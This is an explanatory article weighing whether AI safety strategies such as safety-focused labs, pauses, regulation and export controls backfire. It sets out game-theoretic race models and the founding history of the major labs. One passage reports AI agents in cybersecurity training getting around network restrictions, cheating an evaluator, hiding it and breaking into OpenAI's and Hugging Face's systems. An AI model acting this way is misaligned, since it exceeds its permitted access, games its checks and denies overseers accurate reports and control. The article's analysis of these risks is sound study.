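# When AI safety strategies backfire: how strong are the claims?

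## What does it mean for a safety strategy to backfire?

AI safety strategies are plans for keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Companies can found a laboratory that puts safety first, or halt development when a model looks dangerous. Governments can pass licensing laws, limit chip exports or sign treaties to pause development. All of these strategies rest on guesses about how fast AI will improve, who will build it and whether rivals will cooperate. Critics argue that when those guesses are wrong, some of the strategies backfire, leaving the world in more danger than if nobody had tried them.

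### Frontier labs, compute and leads

A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The top companies are far larger than that figure suggests. Anthropic, one of the American labs, raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

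A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them to improve its outputs. In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text, images and other data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A lab can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A model whose weights are published has open weights. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mainly from these specialised chips. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count and restrict them more easily than they can restrict ideas.

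A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, and leads in AI are short. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That compares classes of model rather than companies, but it gives an idea of the scale. A lab that wants to slow down while ahead and use the time for safety work may have only months to do so. Labs give this as a reason not to slow down at all. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, of September 2026, the computer scientist says that labs admit their products carry catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race.

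No one knows how long the race will last. Timelines are estimates of when AI that could transform or endanger the world will arrive. Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A strategy that needs ten years of diplomacy would be of little use if progress accelerates like this.

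### The dangers

Misuse is the most obvious danger. People could use AI to cripple the computers that run essential services, or to make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

With loss of control, nobody intends the harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The usual remedy is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape control. That judgement looked dated by the summer,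 when agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, as the panel recounts in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. People stopped the agents, and the panel gives no probability or date for anything worse.

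Power can also become concentrated even when AI does exactly what its owners want. Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, describes this worry in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials, who sometimes leak, blow the whistle or resign, but AI systems in the same posts might do none of these things.

Measures against one of these dangers can worsen another. Barak places them on an axis from control to distribution. Restricting the best models to trusted users guards against misuse but leaves the strongest tools with a few people, while releasing them widely gives more people access but makes misuse easier. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar point about the number of companies in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two leading developers could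 coordinate more easily than ten and would be easier for a regulator to monitor. But a tiny group would then hold an extremely powerful technology, which Toner thinks has usually gone badly for everyone else.

### Failing, helping less and doing harm

A strategy backfires if it leaves the world worse off than it would have been without the strategy. This counterfactual comparison is easy to get wrong. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, says they know first aid and starts treating the patient. The treatment does help, so someone watching only the student and the patient would see a benefit. But a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees someone in charge and doesn't call, so the patient misses the better care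 that an ambulance would have brought.

80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest field it recommends for accidents of this kind. People dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups that want different things.

Critics often fail to distinguish strategies that do harm from those that have no effect or help less than expected. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% without some strategy, and its supporters expect to reduce it to 14%. If the chance stays at 20%, the strategy has failed. If it falls to 17%, the strategy has helped less than they hoped. It has backfired only if the chance rises, say to 22%.

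The forum writer RobertM found the same confusion in objections to pausing AI that are based on compute overhang. Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause, so that capability could jump when the pause ends. In *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023), RobertM sorts the objections by what would follow if they were true. Some people claim that the overhang would make a pause harmful on balance. Some claim only that a pause would help less than a naive estimate suggests. Others object to spending effort on a pause, either because the campaign would bring bad publicity or because the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

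Of these, only harm on balance is a reason to turn down a pause that would take no effort to get. A critic who shows that a three-year pause would delay dangerous AI by one year has shown only that the pause would help less than expected. A strategy can also be a worse use of effort than the best alternative and still be better than nothing.

The three outcomes can look alike from outside. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that have users, citations and funding but do no good, or make matters worse without anyone noticing. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a strategy works.

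### How the sign can change

The favoured scenario of a strategy is the future in which it works as its supporters intend. Let *p* be the probability of that future. Suppose the strategy gains *G* there and loses *L* in every other future, both measured in percentage points of catastrophic risk. Its expected gain is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and this is above zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 6, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%, if *L* = 2, and 6/12, or 50%, if *L* = 6. Two people can therefore reach opposite verdicts on a strategy even if they both think the favoured scenario is 40% likely and both expect a gain of 6 points there. If one expects a loss of 2 points elsewhere, that person values the strategy at +1.2 points, while the other, who expects a loss of 6, values it at −1.2.

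If *L* is zero, so is the threshold. A strategy that merely fails outside its favoured scenario is therefore worth trying at any odds, leaving aside the resources it takes to try, so it matters a great deal whether critics have shown that a strategy would do harm or only that it would fail. A smaller benefit matters mostly when there is also a loss: if *G* drops from 6 to 3 while *L* stays at 2, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. A strategy can also backfire in some futures and still be worth trying, if its favoured scenario is likely enough.

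Medicine has a rule of the same form. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) describes a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), or equivalently *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of treatment and *H* its harm. When the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Doctors can take *B* and *H* from the medical literature, but nobody has run a trial of an AI pause, and the values that people put on *G* and *L* are guesses.

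Whether a strategy backfires can also depend on how large the dangers are, which people disagree about. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Toner, observed that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. A measure might halve this chance by confining advanced AI to a few companies, but add 2 percentage points of risk that somebody uses the concentrated power to seize control of a country. By the estimate of someone who starts from 1 in 2, the measure would remove 25 points of risk and add 2, while for someone who starts from 1 in 1,000, it would remove only 0.05 points and add the same 2. The measure breaks even at a starting risk of 4%, well within the range Wiblin described.

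The formula is crude, partly because it allows only two outcomes, when intermediate ones may determine whether a strategy does more harm than good. A campaign for a treaty might have a 30% chance of producing one that everybody obeys (a gain of 6 points), a 40% chance of producing one that some signatories evade, and a 30% chance of producing only bad feeling (a loss of 2 points). If the partly evaded treaty is still worth 1 point, the campaign's expected value is +1.6. If that treaty does 4 points of harm, because only the honest signatories slow down, the expected value is −0.4.

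The formula also gives the same weight to a repairable loss as to a permanent one. A legislature can repeal a bad law and learn from the mistake, so the true loss may be smaller than *L*, but people can't recover from extinction. The decision may also change *p*. *The threshold model revisited*, a later paper on the medical rule, distinguishes the case in which probabilities and utilities are independent from the case in which they aren't. AI strategy often looks like the dependent case, since a country that prepares for a race may start one by doing so.

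*Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of a safety measure precisely enough to tell, without an arbitrary call, whether it helps or harms overall. Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, puts the odds that his own work does more good than harm at "worse than 51/49", and *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives only about 60% confidence that AI safety work as a whole has helped so far. But these two estimates cover a career and an entire field, which have dozens of effects of unknown size. Karnofsky grants that odds of 60/40 become more reasonable as the scope of the work narrows. A claim that one law or export rule backfired is narrower still, and people can check at least parts of it.

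### Questions to ask of a backfire claim

1. Is the mechanism shown, or only supposed? A story about incentives costs little to produce. Records of what companies and governments did after a strategy took effect are worth more. RobertM adds a reason for caution: a claim of backfire usually holds that an indirect effect outweighs the direct one, which does happen, but the starting assumption should be that it doesn't.
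2. What is the counterfactual? Harm that would have come anyway doesn't count against the strategy, and neither does good that would have come anyway count in its favour.
3. How large is the harm, set against the benefit? The ratio of the two fixes the threshold, so a critic who shows a real but tiny harm has not shown much.
4. How likely is the scenario in which the harm occurs? Some harms need a long chain of events, while others need only that rivals go on behaving as they do now.
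5. Can anybody undo it? A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. Laws are easier to reverse, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work. It warns equally that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed.

The table lists the main strategies that critics say backfire, the future each one favours, and the harm critics allege it does in other futures.

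| Strategy | Favoured scenario | Alleged harm in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused frontier labs | Others will build frontier AI anyway, and a careful lab at the front can influence how | The lab adds money, talent and rivalry, and dangerous AI arrives sooner |
| Unilateral stop | Rivals follow, or are too far behind to exploit the gap | Less careful developers take the lead |
| Worldwide pause | States agree, can check on one another, and use the time for safety work | Unused compute piles up, and capability jumps when the pause ends |
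| Open weights | Defenders gain more than attackers, and wide access keeps power spread out | Terrorists and criminals get dangerous capabilities that nobody can take back |
| Safety regulation | Regulators understand the risks and can bind the largest companies | The costs shut out small rivals, and large companies shape the rules |
| Chip export controls | The rival cannot replace the missing chips before the decisive years | The rival builds its own chip industry, and cooperation becomes harder |
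| Safety research and testing | The results make AI safer without making it more capable | The results speed up AI development or create false confidence |

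## What do formal models of an AI race say about safety measures that do harm?

Most of the harms in that table depend on how rivals react. Since at least 2013, researchers have studied such reactions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They write down what each developer wants and knows, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. They can then change one number, such as the size of the danger, to work out the effect of a safety measure after everyone has adjusted to it.

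### Teams that trade safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, *n* teams each have a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

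A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *μ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both then choose *s* = 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1 point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains half a point. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and winning now carries 1 point more risk of disaster, so it also loses half a point. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, the teams choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

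If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and *e* = 1, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. At the leader's safety level, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap were 0.1, it would be 90%. A smaller lead leaves the leader less room for precautions, so a measure that shrinks the lead makes the race more dangerous.

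The table gives the chance of disaster at *μ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, so in these cases founding another lab makes disaster more likely. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because the weak ones take the risks and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins safely. If capability matters far more than risk-taking (*μ* = 5, with *e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

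All the teams also have the same goals, so the model can't represent a founder who cares more about safety than competitors do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include such an entrant. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts everyone's resources towards speed, but a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for careful developers don't reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

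Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that limits on compute can backfire. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of disaster once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raises it if the number is above. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources may leave room for both safety and speed, which a limit would take away. The limit would still delay AGI, but this measure of risk doesn't count the extra time as a benefit.

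We can also use the first model to test the fear that a careful leader only hands the race to somebody worse. Suppose the teams again have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the leader binds itself to full safety. The runner-up can now win with a safety level just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. Although the leader loses, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%, because the winner no longer has to skimp on safety as much. But if the runner-up would take no precautions whatever the leader did, the leader's restraint raises the chance of disaster from about 70% to 100%. Restraint therefore backfires here only if the rival is careless for some reason other than competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, other firms that respond to incentives slow down too.

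### Transparency between rivals

Telling teams about one another can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and on how much capability matters, although governments often treat transparency as a safety measure that can do little harm. In the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. If two teams know only their own capability, revealing everybody's lowers the risk from 56% to 42% at *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, but raises it from 33% to 42% at *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

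These figures assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. In the original model *m* is in effect infinite.

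Publishing capabilities in such a race makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they turn out to be close. The corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead decides the race. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6 and less dangerous below it. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. A disclosure rule could therefore help at first and do harm later.

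Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Secrecy was the problem in the long-range missile race. Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they didn't have, the US Air Force believed them, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that races usually go this way.

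### Near and distant prizes

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when it is a mistake to punish unsafe developers. In their model, two teams work through *W* steps towards "AI supremacy" in some field, which brings a large prize *B*. At each step they also share an income *b* from the products they sell. A safe team pays a cost *c* per step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Monitors may also catch it, and it then earns nothing for that step. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

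When supremacy is near, the prize matters far more than the income. Compared with two safe teams, two unsafe teams finish *v* times as fast but keep only a fraction 1 − *p* of their winnings on average. They do worse if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

With *v* = 1.5 the cutoff is 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78%, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, all teams behave unsafely although they would earn more if they were all safe, so a regulator who enforces safety makes them better off. Above 78%, they are safe without a regulator. Below 33%, enforcement lowers what Han and colleagues call social welfare. At *p* = 20%, for example, unsafe teams earn 1.2 times as much as safe ones, so making them all safe lowers their earnings by a sixth.

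When supremacy is distant, income from products matters much more than speed. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, two safe teams earn about 1 each per step, while two unmonitored unsafe teams earn about 2(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk of a setback. At *p* = 40%, the unsafe teams earn 1.2 each, compared with 1 for safe teams. In a near race with the same risk, the unsafe teams earn 0.9, compared with 1 for safe teams. Strict monitoring can therefore lower welfare in a distant race. At *p* = 20%, unmonitored teams take risks and earn 1.6 each, but if monitors catch every violation, the teams switch to safety and earn 1. Han and colleagues also find conditions in a distant race where teams choose safety on their own but would earn more if encouraged to take risks.

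These results give limited support to the claim that regulation backfires, because they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. Even where enforcement lowers welfare, it still prevents setbacks, and the harm is the developers' lost earnings. The two cutoffs for a near race stay the same if the racers share the setbacks, but the model leaves out harm to the public. If each setback in a near race also caused outsiders a loss ten times what a safe team expects to win, the 33% cutoff would fall to 3%. For a disaster that killed millions of people, it would be close to zero. The model also leaves out the public's gain from getting useful AI sooner. Given both omissions, the result is more relevant to ordinary products than to systems that might cause a catastrophe.

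### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

People who feel safer often take more risks, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation, and it usually cancels part of a safety device's benefit. In an AI race it can cancel more, because a developer can trade the extra safety for an advantage over its competitors.

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster for every unit of performance, so a lab that builds a 10-unit system takes a 20% risk. A safety breakthrough then halves the risk per unit to 1%. If the lab still builds a 10-unit system, the risk falls to 10%. At 15 units the risk is 15%, and at 20 units it is back to 20%. At 25 units it is 25%, higher than before the breakthrough, so the breakthrough has backfired. Total risk rises only if performance grows by a larger factor than the risk per unit falls.

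In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed a model of this kind. In it, companies choose a point on a curve that gives the highest safety available at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises the curve, and companies can use the improvement to increase safety, performance or both. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, reports that competition can cancel the entire safety gain. It also reports that total risk can rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. The group considers that case "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

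In the same model, companies don't compensate for safety improvements if they care so little about safety that they are already building the most capable systems they can. They can't increase performance any further, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. Small improvements are most likely to be offset when companies care somewhat about safety and are limiting performance because of the danger.

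In Armstrong's race, by contrast, making safety easier always reduces the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *μ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a safety breakthrough raises *μ*. With two teams that know only their own capability and *e* = 1, doubling *μ* from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. One difference between the models is that Armstrong's prize has a fixed size, while in Trager's a more capable system earns more, which gives companies a reason to use the safety they have gained to build more capable systems.

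Other models give more support to the idea that total risk could rise. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that compensation can offset or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when rivals are not yet deploying them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, analysed two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. While the more advanced firm is still developing, both face a hazard, the risk per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the firms can see each other stop, they never develop beyond a certain limit, and that lowering the hazard raises this limit.

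Whether total risk rises depends on how profits and hazard change as the technology advances. In one of their examples, the hazard grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, and the firms stop when it reaches 0.8. If it starts at 0.2, they stop after 3.5 units of time, with a 78% chance of a disaster along the way. If a safety improvement halves the hazard at every level of technology, they continue for 5.2 units of time and the chance of a disaster rises to 83%. The improvement adds a fairly safe period at the start, after which the firms face the same dangers as before.

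In another example, firms compete by cutting their costs and the hazard is constant. Halving the hazard from 0.5 to 0.25 makes them continue about twice as long, and the chance of disaster rises slightly, from 25% to 26%. But cutting it to 0.1 lowers the chance to 19%, because further cost-cutting brings in less and less. (Both sets of figures assume that the firms go to the limit, as they do in the equilibria plotted for moderate rivalry.) Overall risk can therefore increase without a very strange model, but only if firms' appetite for further progress stays strong as the technology advances. Nobody has measured that for AI companies.

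### Fear as a reason for restraint

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, which allows pacing, or running research below its maximum speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold at speed *g*, while firms can advance at any speed up to 1. Both firms face a hazard *λ* when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and no danger otherwise. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

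If *λ* is the same everywhere above the threshold, its value determines which equilibria are possible. Permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium when *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because either firm would gain by racing ahead. All-out racing cannot be an equilibrium when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain from a pause. Both equilibria are possible when *λ* is between these two values.

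If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, firms have good reason to pace along the threshold, where the chance of disaster is zero. If a government then finds a way to contain many AI accidents and cuts the hazard by two thirds, to 0.4, the firms race instead, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 55% after two units of time.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 is enough to sustain pacing. Firms have less reason to race past the safety threshold when research moves it forward, but more reason when research only reduces the danger of being past it. This contrast depends on a perfectly safe position that both firms can identify, which real developers don't have.

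Transparency can help these firms sustain pacing because they can respond to each other, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, which choose their safety level once. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival finds out, so the longer a new model stays hidden inside the company, the harder pacing is to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, very slow detection allows an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But in the same model, when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster detection restores it.

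### How much depends on the assumptions

In the simplest models, only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count. At an enmity of 0.9, if winner and loser matter equally and neither knows its own capability, they choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner matters. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only half the danger. The simplest models therefore make a race in which several companies are testing dangerous systems look safer than it would be.

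Developers in these models also know how dangerous the technology is, but in reality even well-informed people disagree enormously about this, as Wiblin observed. This matters because people compensate only for changes in risk that they notice. If the true hazard is again 1.2 but the firms wrongly believe it is 0.1, they are already racing, and the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 70%. Cutting the true hazard to 0.4 lowers that chance to 33%, and nothing offsets the gain. The reverse case, in which only the perceived hazard falls, is worse. If firms are pacing at a hazard of 1.2 and a mistaken test persuades them that it has fallen to 0.4, they start to race and face the full 70%.

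The models mostly leave out governments, apart from the monitors in Han's model and the policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare. Modeling Cooperation lists the lack of regulation among the conditions that make risk compensation worse. In the seat-belt example, a regulator who could hold performance at 10 units would keep the entire benefit of the breakthrough, so a result about safety research alone may not hold when that research is combined with a limit on capability.

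Disasters are also much alike within each model. A disaster in Armstrong's model ends the race with nothing for anybody, and one in Fudenberg and Koh's ends all profits. Neither model includes smaller accidents that might frighten developers into being more careful. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else.

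Few studies have tested how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. This fits the idea that leaders use their lead to develop more safely. It fits less well with the prediction that developers who know they are behind will compete less, at least if they are far behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had much less at stake than the head of a frontier lab.

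The models show that well-meant measures can make a race more dangerous, and they narrow down when this happens. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody has measured the enmity between labs, how decisive the race is or the hazard that companies believe they face. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) partly addresses this by calculating how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from harm that falls on others and from the contest itself, but its figures depend on an assumed path of takeoff. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the work on information, the researchers advise readers not to change their views too much because of any single model, including their own.

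## Have safety-focused labs made the race faster?

Several of the companies now racing to build advanced AI had founders who thought it might endanger humanity. They include DeepMind (founded in 2010 and part of Google since 2014), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). Critics say these labs brought dangerous AI closer. The founders usually answer that somebody was going to build it anyway.

### The bet

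On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public largely through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

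Anthropic's founders made a similar bet six years later. According to *Two Anthropics* (2026), they believed that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful labs reached the frontier, and that a careful lab there could push its rivals to improve by competing with them on safety. Such a lab can also study the most capable models and advise governments with more authority. If it gets ahead, it can slow down and use its lead to do safety work. In its 2023 strategy statement, "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic also acknowledged the danger that this plan's research, though meant to make AI safer, might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

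Founding a safety-focused lab can raise the risk of catastrophe even if the lab is safer than its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if an ordinary company builds the first dangerous AI and 15% if a careful one does. A careful lab with a one-in-three chance of being first lowers the risk by 5 percentage points on average. But its money, discoveries and competition may also cause dangerous AI to be built sooner, which leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking. If the lost time adds more than 5 points of risk, founding the lab has backfired. For a lab with a one-in-ten chance of being first, the limit is 1.5 points. This calculation leaves out any good influence on rivals, which a lab that is unlikely to be first depends on heavily to reduce the overall risk.

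### Warnings that drew in builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take seriously the idea that AI could greatly surpass humanity, and he became the best-known person warning against it. He also helped start two of the labs. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

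Altman's crediting of Yudkowsky suggests that Yudkowsky's warnings sped up the race, but it doesn't show that they did. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted to hasten superintelligent AI, and some of his early influence dates from that period or carried the same excitement. Altman may also have enjoyed giving the credit to one of OpenAI's fiercest critics.

DeepMind would probably have found money a little later without this help. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, recounts that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AI. By late 2012 he had stopped because the field had become too expensive and mainstream. If so, the introduction to Thiel brought DeepMind forward by perhaps two years. It brought the field forward by less, since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in 2012, came from the University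 of Toronto.

OpenAI's founders had more opportunity to affect the pace of the race. Investors liked AI by then, but few people admitted to aiming for AGI. Altman said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that when he talked in 2014 about starting an AGI effort, "people were afraid to talk to me".

People who distrust the existing AI labs have repeatedly responded by founding new ones. Much of the urgency behind OpenAI came from fear of DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. He had already pressed his co-founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. DeepMind's founders worried about AI too, so one cautious lab had alarmed people into founding another. Anthropic's founders then started their own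 lab after falling out with OpenAI's leaders. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023 and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

A good cause also helped OpenAI hire. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make all of OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". He proposed raising their pay, and said they were joking that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. The founding researchers accepted $275,000 a year and some shares, although Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

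These salaries also weaken the charge against OpenAI. Its early recruits had offers from DeepMind, Google and Facebook. Most of them would have worked on AI anyway, so OpenAI mainly changed what they worked on.

### GPT and the future founders of Anthropic

People who later founded Anthropic did much of OpenAI's work on language models. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, he came to this work through safety research. In 2017 he and several colleagues published a method for training AI on human preferences. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and then wanted a language model capable enough to discuss human values.

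GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights in the network). In January 2020 Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data, compute and parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was building for OpenAI, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually.

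According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not to release the results immediately. That would have given OpenAI a lead, and with it time to work on safety. The lead didn't last. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began offering it to outside developers in June.

Researchers at other companies noticed. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their compute and train one giant model. DeepMind moved resources towards language models, partly at the urging of a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI in 2019 with a memo in favour of scaling. Researchers at Facebook asked for the resources to do the same, but their managers refused. Google's leaders also didn't adopt Dean's plan until they were alarmed by ChatGPT.

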